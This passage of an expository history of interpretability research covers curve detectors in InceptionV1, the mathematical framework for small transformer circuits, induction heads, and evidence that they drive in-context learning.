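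In all these trials, the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. So people who had seen only the images that activated a unit most could say little about how it responded to other images.

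Unlike the ten curve detectors, the units in this experiment were a random sample. Still, the result is a reason to distrust quick labels for neurons that nobody has studied as closely as neuron 379. It also makes sampling across that neuron's whole range look more important than it did in 2020.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves because photographs do not come labelled with the radius and angle of every curve. They borrowed this method from research on animal vision. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The neurons also responded whether or not the shapes were filled in or coloured. These results rule out clocks, wheels and other objects as the cause, and they are the best evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general.

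The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and even somewhat to straight edges at the right angle, which can be seen as curves of infinite radius. This suggested they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To check, Cammarata and colleagues drew pairs of straight lines meeting at a corner. The neuron responded when either line ran along the curve it detects, and most when the whole corner came closest to that curve. As they rounded the corner off in stages, the strongest response rose each time. They could not test every shape, but sharp corners were a sensible place to look for a failure.

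The drawings also showed that changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. Edge detectors in the network's second layer are fragile in the same way. A neuron can therefore detect curves in general and still respond very differently to two curves that look almost identical.

Oddly, the neurons also respond a little more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This may be because the training photographs include wheels and clocks, which have spokes and marks around their rims. It may also be a by-product of how the network builds line detectors. Cammarata and colleagues listed several such explanations without favouring any.

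To test whether all ten neurons formed a family, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one of them. The neuron's response fell gradually on either side of its best angle, and as it faded, the neuron for the next angle began to respond. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the ten neurons responded to curves for unrelated reasons. However, plots of the responses to drawn curves showed two large gaps in coverage and some smaller ones, which the researchers attributed partly to "double curve" neurons that respond to two quite different angles.

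### Reading a curve from the weights

The remaining three arguments concern how the network builds and uses the detectors. Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers, and mixed3b is the third. The preceding layer, mixed3a, has simpler curve detectors that also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Line detectors and these simpler curve detectors are the most important inputs to the curve detectors in mixed3b.

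A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. Olah and colleagues found that when both detect curves facing the same way, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The later neuron gets its largest input when the early detector fires at every point along that curve, which happens when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. When the early detector responds to curves facing the opposite way, the weights along the curve are negative.

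An invented example with small numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the later neuron detects arches, and that this grid joins it to an early arch detector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 3 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A second grid joins the neuron to an early detector for cups, which are upside-down arches. It has −2, −3 and −2 in the middle of the second row, −2 at each end of the third row, and zeros elsewhere. The neuron also has a constant of −1. Three images then give three different results:

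1. An arch lies exactly along the positive weights. The early arch detector outputs 1 in each of those five cells, and the cup detector outputs nothing. The sum is 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, and the constant brings it to 10.
2. A straight line runs along the second row. The early arch detector responds weakly, with 0.3 in each cell. The sum is 0.3 × (−1 + 2 + 3 + 2 − 1) = 1.5, and the constant brings it to 0.5.
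3. A cup has its lowest part in the middle of the second row and its ends in the top corners. Only the early cup detector fires, with 1 in each of those five cells. The sum is −2 − 3 − 2 + 0 + 0 = −7, and the constant brings it to −8. The ReLU turns this into 0.

The real neuron 379 showed the same order in photographs, with matching curves at the top, straight lines near zero and opposed curves at the bottom. This agreement is useful because the weights and the photographs are separate sources of evidence. The grids for the other detectors look similar but rotate with the angle of the curve, so understanding one neuron is enough to understand most of the family.

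Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves might make the neurons fire. That supports purity, but they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and something other than labelled curves must produce 45% of neuron 379's output.

The sixth argument is that neurons in the next layer that receive strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights connect them as one would expect. One of these neurons, for instance, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. This pattern would be strange if the curve detectors were really clock detectors. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers identified these later neurons mostly from their visualizations and photographs, and the problems with both kinds of evidence apply here too.

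### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The last argument was the most ambitious. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, took what they had learned and wrote the weights of a curve-detecting network themselves, without any training. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the procedure. They sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and worked out how each family feeds the next. Then they set the weights of a blank network to reproduce this sequence:

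1. Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at one angle, combine into rough line detectors.
2. The rough line detectors combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors.
3. These combine into the final curve detectors.

The circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to choose one at a time. But each family consists of rotated copies, so a single pattern could set the weights for every angle.

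Cammarata and colleagues tested the copy with the same kind of drawn curves they had used on the original. The copy's neurons "approximate the natural ones" over a range of radii and angles. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, also describes the copy as reproducing the main findings from the trained network. The copy was worse at ignoring colour and texture, which the originals do well.

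Unlike the other arguments, this result rules out the objection that the description of the circuit is too vague to be wrong, because a vague description would not produce working weights. Rabiza goes further and takes the match as evidence that the description accurately reflects how InceptionV1 detects curves. That is reasonable for the large weights, since the researchers copied their layout. But the copy shows only that the described steps are enough to detect drawn curves. The trained network may do more, and the trouble with colour and texture suggests that it does, possibly through some of the small, unexplained weights.

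A harder test is to replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and see whether the network still classifies photographs correctly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the handmade neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no percentage, and one of his open problems is how much of the performance a handmade circuit can recover, for example if it includes colour. A percentage would mean little unless we also knew how much accuracy the network loses when the ten neurons, out of 480 channels in the layer, are removed. If removing them hardly changes overall accuracy, as with the bed detector that Zhou and colleagues removed, even a poor copy would seem to restore most of the performance.

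### The rest of the thread

Besides the articles on curves and high-low frequency detectors, five others followed *Zoom In*. An overview of the first five layers sorted every neuron into groups, and its writers warned that some groups were real families and others just convenient labels. An article on equivariance showed that networks learn many rotated, mirrored or otherwise transformed copies of the same feature, with weights that share the symmetry. Another collected techniques for displaying weights so that people can read them. Voss and colleagues found that when a layer splits into parallel branches, related neurons gather in the same branch. According to *Distill: Branch Specialization*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features in mixed3b were in the branch with 5×5 convolutions. The last article reported that weights in the final layer of common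 image models form horizontal bands, and investigated why.

These articles widened the range of examples but did not repeat the full set of tests. Olah and colleagues thought all seven arguments would work for high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment, but acknowledged that some of the methods would take a lot of effort for higher-level neurons. A few lines of code can draw a curve to test a curve detector. For the equivalent test of a dog-head detector, they suggested rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog from different angles.

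### The curve detectors that the survey missed

The gaps between the ten neurons' angles stayed unexplained until Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the same network with sparse autoencoders, whose features can each combine several neurons. She trained one on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, giving it eight times as many features as the branch has neurons, and repeated the earlier tests with drawn curves.

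Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at several of the angles that had no dedicated neuron. The network represented those curves across several neurons, so researchers who examined one neuron at a time could not find them.

Gorton also looked at neuron 359, one of the double curve neurons. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features. Two responded to one curve each, and the third still responded to both. She suspected the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more versions with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, as expected if she was right. In another case, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

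Gorton presented these as examples and did not claim to have surveyed the layer systematically. Her choice of a single branch also mattered. When she later trained autoencoders on all the branches of mixed3b together, she found many features spread across several of them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature in the layer had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Voss and colleagues were therefore right that curve detectors are concentrated in that branch, though the separation is less clean than it appears from counting neurons.

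Of Cammarata and colleagues' four claims, the family claim changes most. The rotated photographs and the weights both show that the ten neurons are rotated versions of one another, but these neurons are only part of the network's set of curve detectors. The causality and generality claims remain well supported, since Gorton's method recovered the known detectors without being set up to look for curves. Purity is still uncertain. Gorton's results make it less surprising that 45% of neuron 379's output came from images not labelled as curves, because a neuron that helps to represent other features will sometimes fire for them.

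They also limit what the 5×5 grids can explain. A grid fully describes the connection between two neurons, but if some curves are spread over many neurons, a full account of curve detection also needs the weights between these combinations of neurons. Gorton did not trace these connections. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread over more than one layer, which further complicate the task, and leaves an account of the whole network to later work.

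## December 2021: taking small transformers apart

Several members of the circuits group had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, an AI company, and turned to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to reverse-engineer these models as the circuits thread had done with InceptionV1. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, has 96 layers, and most of its weights belong to neurons. Elhage and colleagues started by training transformers with zero, one or two layers and no neurons. They could explain these models almost completely, and they found induction heads in the two-layer ones.

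### From tokens to predictions

A transformer's vocabulary typically has about 50,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rare ones split into several. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which becomes "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism".

The embedding matrix, $W_E$, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the text has its own stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the stream at each position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

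$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

Most transformers alternate between two kinds of layer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and process each position separately. Attention layers contain attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. They move it only from earlier positions to later ones, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

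Each layer changes the residual stream only by adding to it. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to get "virtual weights" that connect the two directly. Olah's group had similarly multiplied pairs of convolutions in InceptionV1, but they had to ignore a ReLU in between. In the transformer, the only complication is layer normalization, which rescales each vector as it enters a layer.

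The same linearity makes the stream hard to interpret. If one rotated the stream, as Bau and colleagues had rotated a layer of an image network, and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no particular reason for any one of the stream's 768 numbers to mean anything.

Many neurons also share the stream's limited dimensions. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier layers have written to the stream with 100 neurons for every dimension, and the 25 later layers have just as many neurons that will read from it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing the negative of what is already there. They preferred tracing the separate paths through the stream to studying its contents directly.

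### Two circuits in every attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. At each position, it multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get three shorter vectors, the query, key and value. The head then works in three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one. Each dot product is an attention score.
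2. It applies softmax to the scores, which gives weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$ and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$x_i^T\,W_Q^TW_K\,x_j$$

so the queries and keys matter only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^TW_K$. This is the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. If $A_{ij}$ is the resulting weight on position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

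$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Multiplying the matrices together this way lets researchers study which tokens a head draws on separately from what effect those tokens have, but the products are too large and slow to compute to be practical for running a transformer.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs together, so each can be studied on its own. Elhage and colleagues also suggested running a model twice, recording its attention weights on the first run and reusing them on the second. With these weights frozen and layer normalization ignored, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of its input tokens.

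### What models with no layers and one layer can do

A transformer with no layers only embeds each token with $W_E$ and unembeds it with $W_U$. Its logits are $W_UW_E\,t_i$, where $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another. After "Barack", for example, it should give "Obama" a high probability. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to unembedding, and this path tends to supply word pairs that more general rules don't cover.

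One attention layer adds a second term:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j$$

Each head $h$ can therefore be described by two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table $W_E^TW_{QK}W_E$ gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The table $W_UW_{OV}W_E$ gives the effect of each earlier token on the logit of each possible next token. Together they describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, a gap, the current token and the next one. In "keep … in mind", a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Another skip-trigram runs from "Israel" to "K" to "nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

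This split into two tables causes predictable errors. A head that handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". It then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever word it attended from, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. They had not measured how much the errors hurt the model's performance, but they had explained mistakes that would be baffling without looking at the weights.

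Most heads in the one-layer model were devoted to copying. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised the logits of those tokens. Some heads could also complete a name that had been a single token earlier but was now split in two. For example, "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" when it follows an opening quotation mark. At "R", a head could attend to the earlier whole token and predict "alph".

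Each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues knew what every entry meant, but nobody could keep all the entries in mind, so whether anyone fully understands such a model depends on what "understand" means. They compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a huge database.

### How heads combine across two layers

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer read a residual stream that contains the first layer's output. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues called Q-, K- and V-composition. In the table, 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one.

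| Type | Matrix product | What the earlier head's output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $(W_{QK}^{(2)})^T W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | What the current token matches |
| K-composition | $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | Which earlier tokens match it |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | What the later head copies |

V-composition combines two movements of information into one. If one head in each of two layers attends to the previous token, the pair can carry information forward by two positions. Elhage and colleagues called such a pair a virtual attention head. Large models could contain many of them, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Q- and K-composition instead change where the later head attends, which no single head could reproduce.

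To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of each matrix product, divided it by the sizes of its two factors, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their original results for a two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, and it linked several second-layer heads to a single first-layer head. Olah later reported that a bug had made the group's software compute a different quantity, which happened to pick out induction heads. The corrected diagram still shows the main link, but also more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens.

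Many virtual heads that are each unimportant could still matter in total, so Elhage and colleagues also ran an ablation:

1. They ran the model and saved all its attention weights, which they reused in every later run.
2. They ran it again, saved each head's output, but added zeros to the residual stream instead. This left only the direct path.
3. They ran it a third time and added the outputs saved in step 2, which no earlier head had influenced. This brought back the heads but not the virtual heads.
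4. They repeated step 3 with the newly saved outputs, which brought back the virtual heads as well.

The loss improved little in the last step. So for this model, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" could safely ignore V-composition and concentrate on what determined where the second layer's heads attended.

### The induction head, step by step

The first-layer head that took part in K-composition mostly attended to the previous token. Such a previous-token head writes into each position's vector which token came before it. A second-layer head can then use this information in its keys. Its score from position $i$ to position $j$ includes the term

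$$t_i^T\;W_E^T\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,W_E\;t_{j-1}$$

This compares the current token with the token just before position $j$. If the product of the four matrices in the middle gives a high value when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. An OV circuit that copies will then make the model more likely to predict that token next.

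Take the sequence A B C A, and suppose that a match adds 5 to the attention score while everything else scores 0. At the final A, the numbers are:

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

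Now suppose the OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of any token that receives the head's full attention. B's logit rises by 0.98 × 4 ≈ 3.9, while those of A and C barely change. That multiplies B's odds by about 50. If the rest of the model gave B a probability of 1%, the head raises it to about 34%. If B comes next, the loss at that position falls from 4.6 nats to 1.1.

Real texts need a much stronger match. Among 1,000 positions, a score of 5 would give B a weight of only 13%, with the other 999 sharing the rest. A score of 12 would bring it back above 99%. When the current token has not appeared before, a trained induction head in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the stream.

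#### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position, not on earlier tokens. Suppose the first token in the example is D instead of A, so the sequence is D B C A. B no longer follows an A, so there is no reason to predict it. But a one-layer head gives B the same attention score from the final A as before, because neither token has changed or moved. An induction head has to score B differently in the two sequences, which requires an earlier layer to have added information about the preceding token to B's vector.

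The heads that predicted "alph" after "R" could do so only because the earlier token contained the complete name, "Ralph". Other one-layer heads can copy an earlier token that often follows the current one in general, but they rely on statistics learned in training. An induction head can repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in the training data.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help predict such a sequence, and the model had seen nothing like it in training. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the same heads helped complete the names "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

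### Finding induction heads from the weights

These tests watched the heads at work. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to identify an induction head from its weights alone, which meant checking two tables with billions of entries each. They used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so:

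$$Mv = \lambda v$$

Let $M$ be the table that describes a head's copying, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$. A positive eigenvalue then means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, such as plural words that make other plural words more likely. A negative one means that the mixture lowers its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. One convenient summary is the ratio

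$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. By this kind of measure, ten of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were clearly copying, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

The test is not conclusive. For a vocabulary of two tokens, consider the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

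Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But its second column shows that attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 4 and lowers the second token's by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such cases exist and described positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying on average. They also tried other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, with similar results.

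The same method can test for prefix matching, where a head attends to tokens that came just after an earlier copy of the current token. Here $M$ is the product of matrices that compares the current token with each position's preceding token. Positive eigenvalues suggest that the attention score is high when those two tokens are alike. When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by both measures, all the induction heads fell in the corner where copying and prefix matching were strongest.

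The researchers found positive eigenvalues for both tables, as the theory predicted. This was a real test of the theory, although on a small number of heads. They had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because strong composition could just as well have produced a matrix with mostly negative eigenvalues, or an even mixture.

### How much of the real heads this explains

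The two positive results do not show that the simple mechanism accounts for most of what an induction head does. In *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, Chan and colleagues (2022) measured how much it accounts for in another two-layer, attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Their method replaces every input that is irrelevant under the hypothesis being tested with the corresponding input from a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform just as well.

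They used only predictions that followed tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these was 0.160. When they gave the two induction heads a random other text, it rose to 0.213. They then restored only the inputs that the simple account considers important and measured how much of the difference of 0.053 came back:

| Restriction on the induction heads | Loss difference recovered |
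|---|---|
| Values come only from token embeddings | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from token embeddings | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

By this measure, the simple account is badly incomplete. Chan and colleagues then refined it in steps. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. Allowing for the average effect of the first-layer heads raised the recovery to 62%. Letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, which suggests that the induction heads respond more strongly when a longer stretch of text matches. Some first-layer heads also gather information from every earlier copy of the current token. A fairly specific version of the account that allowed for this recovered 86%, and a looser one 91%.

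The refinements all keep the main idea of a previous-token head and the copying of embeddings. Elhage and colleagues had called the version with a single previous-token head the minimal way to build an induction head, and had described more elaborate versions that match tokens further back. When Chan and colleagues asked some of the Anthropic researchers to guess the result for the simple account, their guesses were roughly right, though readers who took the A B C A example as a full description of a trained head would have guessed much less accurately.

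The simple rule also does not settle which successor a head favors when A has appeared several times with different ones, because every successor gets the same match score. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, examined this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model far larger than those Elhage and colleagues took apart. Some of its induction heads favored the latest successor and others the earliest. Some used the tokens before A to select the successor that was more likely to recur.

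### A different mechanism in GPT-2

A head can also behave like an induction head without relying on a previous-token head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream. Heads can copy this vector like any other information. In A B C A, the mechanism works as follows:

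1. At the final A, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the current vector.
2. A later head reads this position into its query through Q-composition and shifts it forward by one, to 2.
3. The later head attends to position 2, where it finds B, and copies B.

The shift is easy if the model represents positions as angles. If position $p$ corresponds to a point on a circle at angle $\alpha p$, then moving forward by one position means rotating that point by $\alpha$:

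$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha(p+1)\\ \sin\alpha(p+1)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha p\\ \sin\alpha p\end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix can do this for all positions at once, so the later head's query weights can include the rotation. Anthropic's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, has exercises in which readers write out the weights for both mechanisms by hand, much as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve detectors. The exercises show that the earlier head needs weights that discourage it from attending to its own position, because the best match for the final A is itself.

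The models that Elhage and colleagues trained could not use this mechanism because they add position information only when computing queries and keys. Heads in such a model can attend by position but can't copy a position from one token to another. The same applies to models with rotary attention, a popular way of encoding position. McDougall notes in his illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* (2023) that a model might compute positions itself and store them in the residual stream, but he knew of no evidence that any model does so to build induction heads. He adds that induction heads using Q-composition seem to form less easily even where they are possible.

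GPT-2 is therefore a small example of weak universality, and testing only for K-composition with a previous-token head could miss an induction head that works by position.

### Where the exact account stops

Elhage and colleagues also saw many induction heads in much larger models, again built mainly on K-composition with previous-token heads. They already suspected that these heads were central to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions from information in its prompt. But the equations they used to explain the small models do not extend to large ones, mainly because large models have MLP layers. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to its inputs, so researchers cannot reduce it to matrix multiplication as they can with attention when the attention weights are held fixed.

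MLP layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The equations could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads take input from MLP layers or pass output to them. Elhage and colleagues expected to need the circuits thread's methods to understand MLP layers, but they had made little progress. Neurons about 5% of the way through their models often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, but the researchers could not explain most other neurons and suspected superposition.

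In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues still could not reverse-engineer an induction head in a model with MLP layers, so for those models they relied on indirect evidence, such as how heads behave on repeated random text and when they form during training.

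## March 2022: the case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues used this indirect evidence to argue that induction heads might supply most in-context learning in transformers of any size, including the largest language models. Exact copying could hardly account for that much, so their proposal includes a looser kind of induction head. If A′ B′ appeared earlier in a text, such a head predicts B when it reaches A, where A resembles A′ and B resembles B′. For example, if A′ and B′ are neighbouring words in an English sentence and A is the French for A′, the head would predict the French for B′.

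They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and organized it into six arguments:

1. Induction heads form in the same short period of training in which in-context learning jumps.
2. A change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to form also brings the jump forward.
3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. In a large model, some heads that copy random text also translate or match abstract patterns.
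5. The mechanism found in small models should produce in-context learning, and it could work on abstract features as well as tokens.
6. Small and large models look alike on most measurements, so the same mechanism is probably at work in both.

The data come from 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models have one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each during training. Another six models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots of each. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, all in small models.

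### Two ways to measure in-context learning

Most people knew in-context learning as few-shot learning, which GPT-3 had made famous in 2020. A prompt contains a few worked examples, such as sums or translated sentences, and the model completes a new one. Few-shot accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how a model's loss falls from the beginning of a text to the end, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in a 2020 study of scaling laws.

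Their measure, the token-loss difference, is

$$\text{loss at the 50th token} - \text{loss at the 500th token}$$

averaged over many texts. By the 50th token, a model has usually seen enough to recognize the language and the kind of document, so the measure mostly leaves out those easy early gains. The 500th token is close to the end of the 512-token texts that they used for testing.

Using the token-loss difference saved Olsson and colleagues from having to choose tasks, but it combines everything that makes later tokens easier to predict, including repeating a character's name and working out a rule from examples. They acknowledged that the measure does not isolate specific behaviours. They thought loss correlates on average with performance on tasks, but their main experiments measured only the loss. A mechanism could therefore explain most of the token-loss difference and still contribute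 little to few-shot accuracy.

### Which heads count as induction heads

Because they could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do. An induction head must do two things when a sequence of random tokens repeats:

- Prefix matching: it attends to earlier tokens that came just after a copy of the current token or of the last few tokens.
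- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The random tokens rule out simple copying heads that rely on which words often follow one another.

To score prefix matching, they repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention each head gave to the right earlier positions. To score copying, they converted each head's output directly into logits. This score runs from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the token it attends to. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures based on eigenvalues, so the new definition identified much the same heads as the old analysis.

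The definition does not depend on how a head works, so it also includes heads that find their target by position, as some in GPT-2 seem to do. In the models with more than 16 layers, it excludes a few heads that attend to the right token but have a negative copying score. Olsson and colleagues did not know what these heads were for.

### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly during training. The token-loss difference used to measure it stayed below 0.15 nats at first, climbed to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed.

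With a difference of 0.4 nats, the probability of the correct token is typically higher at the 500th position by a factor of

$$e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$$

After the jump, a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 20% at the 50th position gives it about 30% at the 500th. Before the jump, the probability rose by a factor of less than 1.16, which would take 20% to about 23% at most.

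Induction heads formed in the same period, when the prefix-matching scores of some heads suddenly rose. Olsson and colleagues called this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. In the large models, it came about 1–2% of the way through training. It also appears as a bump in the ordinary loss curve, the only place where the loss starts to fall faster instead of levelling off. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would not show on the curve, so a bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions.

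One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and the lack of induction heads could explain why.

Changes in individual predictions connect the jump more closely to copying. Olsson and colleagues compared models before and after the phase change on the *Harry Potter* paragraph that Elhage and colleagues had used. Most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would make this new mistake, and a general improvement in language modelling would not explain it. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that one paragraph is only an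 illustration.

The researchers also recorded each model's loss on 10,000 tokens from different texts at each training snapshot, then plotted the two main directions in which these losses varied. On this plot, the path of every model with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change.

#### Reasons for caution about the timing

A scheduled change in the training settings could in principle have caused all of these changes at once. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, changed at about 5 billion tokens in the small models, but this caused only a slight kink in their loss curves. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is harder to rule out. It rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the paper's description of the small models puts their phase change at 1–3 billion tokens, earlier than the 2.5–5 billion in the main argument, so the two overlapped.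 But the learning rate also rose in one-layer models, which had no phase change.

The timing is less precise in the large models because Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot only each time the number of training steps doubled. One snapshot comes at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two curves that rise between the same two snapshots may have risen at different times.

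The most important doubt is that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may share a common cause. During the phase change, models may learn a general ability to combine layers, which induction heads require. Many other mechanisms could then form at the same time as induction heads and cause much of the improvement.

#### What determines when induction heads form

Later work makes the agreement between models look less surprising. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters and added public models of up to 7 billion. They found that two training settings largely determine how many tokens a model processes before induction heads start to form:

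$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here *B* is the number of texts in each training step and *C* is the number of tokens in each text. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 texts and 410 million for batches of 512. Its predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

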